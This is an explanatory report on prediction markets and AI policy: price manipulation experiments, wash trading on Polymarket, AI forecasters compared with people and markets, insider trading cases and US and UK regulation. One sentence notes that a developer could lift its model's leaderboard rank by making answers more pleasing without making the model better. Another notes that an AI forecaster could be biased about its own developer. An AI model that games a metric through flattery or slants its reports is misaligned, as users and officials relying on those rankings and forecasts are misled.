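Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so they have no interest on it to lose. Their long-range forecasts are still hard to trust because so few have resolved. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They advise governments to use such forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, and to decide in advance which observable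 events should prompt a change of plan.

### Moving the price on purpose

If officials act on market prices, somebody will want to manipulate them. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that this can improve a market. In their model, a manipulator wants the price near a target unknown to the other traders. Because those traders know that somebody may be trading for reasons unrelated to the facts, well-informed people can expect to make more money and have more reason to trade, which makes the average price more accurate.

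Suppose an AI bill in the $1,000 market above has a 50% chance of passing, and a lobbyist pushes the price up to 80% to make the bill look unstoppable. He pays $916 for contracts worth $693 on average, an expected loss of $223. Anyone who knows the true chance can push the price back to 50% and expect to gain that $223. This correction happens only if such a person exists, has the money and is paying attention.

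Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long the effect of a manipulative bet lasts on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they picked markets at random and bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points in some and lower it by five in others. They left a third group alone. The bets opened a gap of ten points between the raised and lowered markets, which other traders only partly corrected over the next 60 days. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

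This may be partly because traders learn from prices. Someone with no strong opinion who sees a price of 55% may take it as evidence and not trade against it. Correction was faster where traders had more information. In the first week, prices moved 33% of the way back in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the rest. They moved 47% of the way back where Metaculus carried the same question and 23% where it didn't, though the second difference could more easily be due to chance.

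These markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and the experimenters excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. They later repeated the test on 110 markets that paid out in a currency redeemable for dollars, shifting prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Again, other traders only partly reversed the change. The results are compatible with Hanson and Oprea's theory, since few informed people will study a question for the chance to win a few dollars. Policymakers should give little weight to a price from a market this small, even if it looks reasonable.

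An AI company has many reasons to care about market prices that concern it. A high probability that it will pause training could alarm investors before it goes public, and a low probability that a safety bill will pass could discourage the bill's supporters. Rivals may want to push the same prices the other way. Politicians have bet on themselves to look like winners, as Rasooly and Rozzi note. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford to move the price in a market as thin as the one on whether the US government would remove public access to an Anthropic model. None of these studies documents an AI company manipulating a market, but on Polymarket, where accounts could be anonymous, manipulation would have been hard to notice.

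Suspicion of manipulation can also be enough to make decisions worse. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which people playing managers chose policies with the help of a market. When they suspected manipulation, they made too little use of the prices and chose worse policies, even if nobody had interfered.

### Trading with oneself

Wash trading can inflate a market's trading volume, which readers often take as a sign that the price reflects many opinions. In wash trading, one person or a group of accomplices trades back and forth without taking any real position. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study first released in November 2025, examines Polymarket's complete trading record from November 2022 to October 2025 for signs of it.

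The researchers gave each account a score for how consistently it closed the positions it opened. Many honest traders do this too, so they adjusted each account's score towards those of the accounts it had traded with, and repeated this step until the scores settled. Accounts that consistently closed their positions and traded almost entirely with similar accounts ended up with high scores. They classified trades between high-scoring accounts as probable wash trades.

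By this estimate, wash trades made up nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume over the whole period. The weekly share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. It averaged 45% in sports markets and 12% in politics markets. Transfers of money between the suspect accounts support many of the findings, but nobody can confirm the figures because there is no list of proven wash trades to compare them with.

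Wash traders were probably trying to look active rather than to move prices, because users expected Polymarket to reward active accounts with a new cryptocurrency. Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities, which made wash trading easy. But it also ranked the markets on its home page by recent volume, so wash trading could draw attention to a contract. The totals in Schwarz's Asterisk study presumably include some of these trades. An official can't correct the volume of a politics market by subtracting 12%, because the share of wash trading varied widely. In election markets it averaged 17% and reached 95% in one week of March 2025.

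Even genuine trading can produce a misleading probability. For *Prediction Laundering*, Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) followed Polymarket's large traders and discussion forums and interviewed 27 people as they browsed the site. They argue that the single percentage hides whose trades produced it, including those of wealthy individuals and people who are hedging. A chip exporter, for instance, might buy Yes on new export controls as insurance, at a price above its own estimate of the chance, and push up the apparent probability.

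### What counts as the best model

Even a perfectly accurate price is of little use to policymakers if the market measures the wrong thing. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI resolve according to Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Schwarz objects in Asterisk that AI experts do not consider this a credible measure, and that a week is too short to help with any decision. A developer could raise its model's ranking by making the answers more pleasing, without making the model any better at writing software or designing a virus. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities would therefore learn very little from the price.

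Empiricrafting sets four tests for a contract. Somebody must be able to check the result, the data must continue to be published in the same form, no trader should be able to influence the outcome, and enough people must care to trade. A question on whether AI will cause a breakfast cereal's sales to double fails the first test, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. A contract on employment in a large occupation passes the first three. It would not separate AI's effect on jobs from other causes, but someone planning a retraining programme may not need it to.

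Questions about AI capabilities often rely on measures that don't stay useful for long. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks tend to saturate within two years of release, meaning that the top models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. A five-year contract on a benchmark score could therefore be settled early and give officials no information about the later years.

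Forecasts on broadly worded questions are also hard to interpret. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap reflects the time needed to put AI to work across the economy, but Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a question is framed can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A minister who hears only that experts expect "human-level AI" by a certain date does not know which milestone they mean.

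Unclear wording is more dangerous when money is at stake. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks traders who exploit a gap between a contract's rules and its obvious meaning are a bigger everyday threat than the more lurid scandals. When traders do this, the price reflects the rules, as it did in the last weeks of Manifold's RAISE Act market, but most readers see only the headline.

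### AI forecasters against people and markets

AI systems can now produce forecasts without a crowd. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the latest comparison by Metaculus, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best people still have an edge individually, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

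The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 on the institute's own benchmark. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute extrapolated from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with an outdated human record. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute had already acknowledged the same limitation and planned a new human round for the autumn. Metaculus's summer result does not have this weakness, since people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

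A harder test is whether AI can improve on a market price. ForecastBench gives entrants the price from ten days before their forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 entries as of August and found that 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted that price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest, and each significantly beat the price when tested alone, without that correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to test them alone because others had singled them out before the analysis.

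Dominus also compared the benchmark's own basic models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lack the search tools and other aids of the best systems, so the gap exaggerates how much a system like Cassi's depends on the market price. Still, a good part of the apparent AI skill on such questions may come from the traders who set the price.

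Results from betting real money conflict. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a 57-day test in which six AI models all lost money on Kalshi, between 16% and 30.8% of their stakes, and lost about 1.1% on average on Polymarket. A founder of the AI forecasting company Preseen told Astral Codex Ten that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Both could be true, since Preseen's system is specialised and traders who lose money seldom publicise their results. Profit also depends on the timing and size of bets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prefer to compare Brier scores, and calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved questions. Schwarz found only a few dozen AI markets, so showing that a system beats the crowd on AI policy in particular will take some time.

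Forecasts on long-range and unusual questions are even harder to judge. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. He doubted both because nobody has tested these systems on such events, but he admitted that he also wanted the treaty to happen. The agreement between the two forecasters is weak evidence, since systems built on similar models may share mistakes.

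Cost may matter more to governments than a small difference in accuracy. One of Alexander's AI forecasts took five minutes and cost $8, while a panel of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Cheap forecasts could also make thin markets more useful. A possible profit of $193 will not pay for a week of an expert's research, but it would cover two dozen AI forecasts. Bots could therefore trade on thousands of contracts that people ignore.

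Alexander expects markets to remain useful as a common reference when AI forecasters disagree, especially if people suspect that a developer or government has biased one of them. An official who asks Anthropic's Claude whether Anthropic will pause training has reason to want a second opinion. A market can also draw on people who know things no AI can find in public sources, such as the engineers who would carry out the pause. Schwarz suspects that many markets that seem to produce new information only make private information public, and that the right insiders probably know far more than anyone else about most short-term questions.

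## Inside information and the law

An engineer who knows that her company will pause AI training next week could buy Yes contracts on a pause at 40 cents and collect a dollar for each. Her purchases would push up the price, which a regulator or a chip supplier could take as evidence that a pause was coming. Some advocates of prediction markets think such trades would make secretive AI companies more transparent, but her employer and US prosecutors would call the trades a misuse of confidential information.

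### What insiders' trades reveal and what they cost

The law professor Henry Manne defended insider trading in 1966, arguing that it moves share prices towards their true value before companies publish the news. Hanson makes a similar case for prediction markets, and Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the site for giving people a financial reason to reveal what they know. The argument has some force for AI companies, whose staff see test results, security failures and delays long before outsiders do. Many have signed confidentiality agreements, but a trade from an anonymous account could convey some of this information without anyone speaking to a journalist.

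Other traders pay for insiders' information, though. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed how in a 1985 model. Suppose a contract stands at 50%, insiders who know the outcome place 10% of orders, and everyone else buys Yes or No at random. Then 55% of orders will be for Yes if the answer is Yes (the insiders' 10% plus half of the other 90%), and 45% if it is No. A single order for Yes therefore raises the probability to 55%, and anyone selling Yes must charge 55 cents to break even. An ordinary trader who buys Yes pays that price for a contract worth 50 cents on average.

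If insiders place 30% of orders, the ordinary trader's expected loss rises from five cents a contract to 15. The public learns more from each order, but ordinary traders losing that much will soon stop trading, leaving the insiders with nobody to trade with. Losing ordinary traders does the most harm to thin AI markets, which have few traders to begin with.

Employers object that a trade can leak a secret to everyone at once, because rivals can see the price of a contract on a product launch as easily as regulators can.

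Insiders can also bring about the event they have bet on. A safety tester who stakes $10,000 at 20 cents on her company delaying a model gains $40,000 if the delay happens, which gives her a reason to fail the model, just as a bet on an early release would give her a reason to pass it. Even an honest test result would look suspect if colleagues learned of the bet. In most AI markets, a $10,000 bet would move the price substantially, which limits the temptation but also the reward for revealing what she knows.

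### Bets on OpenAI's plans

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

The financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions on OpenAI-related events as suspicious. They were held in 60 wallets, the cryptocurrency accounts that Polymarket's customers use. Shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 wallets with no trading history staked $309,486 on the correct outcome. One person could have controlled several of these wallets, and no public evidence connects them to the dismissed employee. To judge how suspicious the pattern is, one would also need to know how many new wallets staked similar amounts on OpenAI's plans and lost.

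If insiders did place the browser bets, the public learned very little of use from them. Anyone who noticed the bets at the time learned of a product launch slightly early, and policymakers had no decision to make about the launch.

### The Google engineer

The first criminal case against a company employee over prediction-market trades concerns information of even less public value. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer living in Switzerland, looked up unpublished search data in a tool that carried a red "Google Confidential" banner. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, he allegedly used his Polymarket account, AlphaRaccoon, to stake $2,754,092 on markets related to Google's internal information, and made about $1.2 million. One winning bet was that the singer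 D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of the year.

Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo in May 2026 with commodities fraud, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. The CFTC sued him the same day. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) explains the misappropriation theory behind the case. Spagnuolo owed Google a duty of confidentiality and allegedly broke it by trading for himself on Google's information. The commodities charge also requires that the contracts were swaps, a category of derivative that the CFTC regulates. The wire fraud charge instead requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so prosecutors argue at some length in the complaint that the search data had commercial value.

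His lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which cites a Wired report, they do not flatly deny that he used internal information. They argue that the bets were not swaps, that US law does not apply to an Italian betting from Zurich on a foreign platform, and that the data had no commercial value to Google. If the court accepts that the bets were not swaps, the commodities charge fails, and similar charges against AI company staff who bet on a launch might fail too.

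Trading on superior knowledge is misappropriation only if it breaches a duty. A farmer may sell wheat futures because he knows his own harvest will be good. An AI company could in principle let its staff trade on its plans, but it would then be inviting them to take money from the public. An internal market would avoid this. Google has run one in which employees bet on matters such as launch dates. An AI company could run one on whether it will meet its safety commitments and publish the prices, though it would still choose the questions.

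### Trading compared with whistleblowing

For an employee worried about a dangerous model, reporting it is a better option than betting on a prediction market. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks at frontier AI developers if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The report can identify the model, the failed test and the person who ignored it, which a rise or fall in a market price cannot do. Outsiders also cannot tell whether an insider's trade, a rumour or an attempt at manipulation moved the price.

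Unlike a whistleblower, someone who has bet on an accident loses money if a warning prevents it. She profits most by buying quietly and telling nobody until the accident happens.

Whistleblower laws leave gaps that a market might fill. SB 53 was not written for an engineer who merely thinks that a promised safety feature will be late, and an employee who distrusts every official channel may prefer an anonymous trade. But a government that wants to pay people for information can do so without a prediction market. The CFTC gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. That programme covers breaches of commodities law, but a legislature could write a similar one for AI safety.

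### Why the CFTC oversees event contracts

The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on the exchanges it registers. Since 2010 the definition of a swap has included a contract that pays out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A contract on new chip export controls easily meets this definition, since a chipmaker could buy Yes contracts to offset its lost sales.

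The CFTC may block a contract that involves war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or activity that is illegal under state or federal law if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. It can add similar subjects by rule. In 2023 it used this power to block Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, arguing that they involved gaming and that many states prohibit betting on elections. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the CFTC had exceeded its authority, because an election is neither a game nor an illegal activity. An appeals court declined to suspend the ruling, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. The same reasoning would protect contracts on AI bills, since passing a law is not a game or a crime.

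In January 2022 Polymarket paid $1.4 million to settle with the CFTC for operating without registration, and agreed to close the markets that broke the rules. It returned to the US in 2025 by buying QCEX, a small exchange that already had a CFTC licence, for $112 million. Its main international market remains closed to Americans and, according to Slashdot, is administered by a company ostensibly based in Panama. The two markets have different traders and legal protections, so an official who quotes a Polymarket price should check which one it comes from.

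### The states' challenge

Many states say that Kalshi's sports contracts are bets and that the company needs a gambling licence to offer them. Kalshi replies that they are swaps and that only the CFTC can regulate them. The CFTC under President Trump agrees with Kalshi.

Four federal appeals courts have ruled, three of them against Kalshi. The company won only in New Jersey's case, on 6 April 2026, when the Third Circuit held by two votes to one that sports contracts are swaps and that federal law overrides the state's gambling law (ElHachem, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court*). The Sixth Circuit and then the Ninth ruled against the company. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* explains that the Ninth Circuit accepted that a broad reading of "swap" could cover these contracts but rejected that reading as too literal. The court reasoned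 that swaps have traditionally moved an existing risk from one party to another, while a sports bet creates a new one.

On 17 November the Fourth Circuit refused to stop Maryland from enforcing its gambling law against Kalshi. The two judges in the majority ruled on different grounds (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*).

The Supreme Court will probably have to resolve the conflict. New Jersey asked it to hear the case in September, and Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia support the request. The conflict has also spread to the criminal courts. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, reports that Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies in late October, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from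 enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

None of these rulings settles what happens to contracts on AI policy. The closest issue is elections, and the Ninth Circuit sent the question of election contracts back to the lower court (Meggesto, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Upholds State and Tribal Authority Over Sports-Related Event Contracts*). Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, there is a good case that a contract on export controls is a swap, because chipmakers already bear the risk. A weekly contract on which model tops a leaderboard looks more like a sports bet. Even if AI contracts remain legal, a final defeat on sports contracts could hurt them, because most of Kalshi's trading is on sport and the company might not bother with small policy markets without it.

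The CFTC is also changing its own rules. Early in 2026 it withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have barred election contracts. In March its chairman, Michael Selig, said the agency was preparing new guidance and a rulemaking on event contracts, as The Block's *Democrats push 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction markets tied to war* reports.

### What the DEATH BETS Act would bar

The CFTC can decide whether to prohibit contracts on war and assassination. The DEATH BETS Act, from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, would ban them. The Senate passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2026. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes it as the first bill on the industry to pass either chamber. As of 20 November, the House had not voted on it. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will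 have to reintroduce it.

The text that Schiff introduced in the U.S. Congress in March covered any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" war, terrorism or assassination. The version that passed is narrower. According to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026), a contract has to refer expressly to one of the listed subjects, which also include US military operations and an individual's death. A second clause catches contracts that avoid the word but whose outcome would be expected to depend mainly on somebody dying. Applied to AI, the Senate's version would probably work like this:

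| Contract pays out if... | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI accident kills at least 100 people | Barred | The outcome depends on deaths |
| Terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon | Barred | It refers to terrorism |
| US forces use a named model in an operation abroad | Barred | It refers to a US military operation |
| An AI incident causes $500 million in damage | Allowed | The outcome depends on money, even if people also die |
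| The Pentagon agrees to buy a company's models | Probably allowed | A purchase is not a military operation |
| Congress passes an AI bill or the government tightens chip exports | Allowed | Neither is a listed subject |
| A company releases a model or pauses training | Allowed | Neither is a listed subject |

Every mass-casualty count consists of individual deaths, although a lawyer might argue that "an individual's death" does not cover such a count. The change of wording helps the contract on the Pentagon purchase most, because under the old wording an opponent could have said that it "relates to" war.

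The ban would apply only to exchanges and clearinghouses that the CFTC oversees. AI policymakers would lose some contracts on disasters, but prices on long-dated contracts for unlikely events are hard to interpret anyway, and Metaculus could still post the same questions.

A separate proposal, the BETS OFF Act, would harm AI forecasting far more. According to *BETS OFF ACT*, from Rep. Ansari's office, the bill would ban bets on government actions, on outcomes that insiders know in advance, and on matters under one person's complete control. The first category seems to include AI bills and export controls. The others could include model releases and training pauses, depending on how many people at the company share the decision. The bill would protect ordinary traders from insiders mainly by banning the markets where insiders know the most.

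### Officials and legislative staff

The Commodity Exchange Act already prohibits federal employees, members of Congress and congressional staff from using non-public information from their jobs to trade swaps for personal gain. An aide who knows that a committee chair is about to abandon an AI bill cannot lawfully sell Yes contracts on it if those contracts are swaps. If the courts define swaps too narrowly to include such contracts, this protection could disappear, along with part of the case against Spagnuolo.

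Wire fraud law may not cover officials who trade on confidential government plans. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's confidential plans for a regulation were not its property. An official who traded on a draft export rule could make the same argument. That argument would be harder to make about a company's secrets, because the company can show that they are worth money.

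The first test is the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army sergeant whom prosecutors charged in April 2026 over Polymarket bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He allegedly used classified information to place them. Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet* reports that the judge allowed the CFTC to oppose his request to dismiss the case. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors argue the contracts "are inherently economic" and so count as swaps even under the Sixth Circuit's test. A contract on an AI export rule would more easily qualify as inherently economic than one on a president's capture.

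The federal provision on officials does not cover state employees. An aide to Governor Newsom who knew he would veto SB 1047 could have bet on the veto without breaking that provision, though prosecutors might have charged the aide with misappropriation.

Existing law also lets officials bet on their own field if they use only public information, and it is hard to prove what information someone relied on when trading. Banning officials from trading any contracts about matters they work on would be easier to enforce. Representative Ritchie Torres proposed restrictions on federal officials in January 2026, after the Maduro bets. In June a House committee approved what Roll Call's *House panel advances partial prediction market ban* (2026) calls a partial ban. The committee's chairman defended it as a way of "restoring public trust".

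### An earlier government market

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing a market of its own, the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries, and intelligence analysts would have watched the prices. Sample screens on the project's website mentioned the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the plan, which Wyden called "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

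The market never opened, so nobody found out whether it would have helped analysts. Most of its planned questions concerned matters such as economic growth and political stability, but the examples about killing led to its cancellation. An agency that wanted a market on AI risks would face the same danger of cancellation if it began with questions about mass-casualty accidents, and much less if it began with questions about export controls or computing capacity.

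### Britain, the European Union and platforms without stakes

British law treats most event contracts as bets. The Gambling Commission licenses betting exchanges, which may offer markets on politics. Cheating at gambling is a crime, and in 2025 the commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election, including a former Conservative MP who had been an aide to the prime minister. The commission did not need to show that a bet was a financial instrument, the point on which the American cases may fail.

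The European Union has no common gambling law, so each member state decides whether a site needs a licence. Polymarket blocked French users from betting in 2024 after France's regulator began to investigate it. National financial regulators also restrict the sale to ordinary investors of binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing. A contract on an EU AI rule could therefore be legal in one member state and illegal in another.

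Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative avoid most of these rules because their users stake nothing. A forecast without a stake is not a swap, and gambling laws generally apply only when a player risks something of value. Sponsors pay any prizes, so a well-informed forecaster does not take money from the person on the other side of a trade. Duties of confidentiality still apply, so an OpenAI engineer who used secret launch plans to win a forecasting tournament could lose her job, just as the Polymarket trader did.
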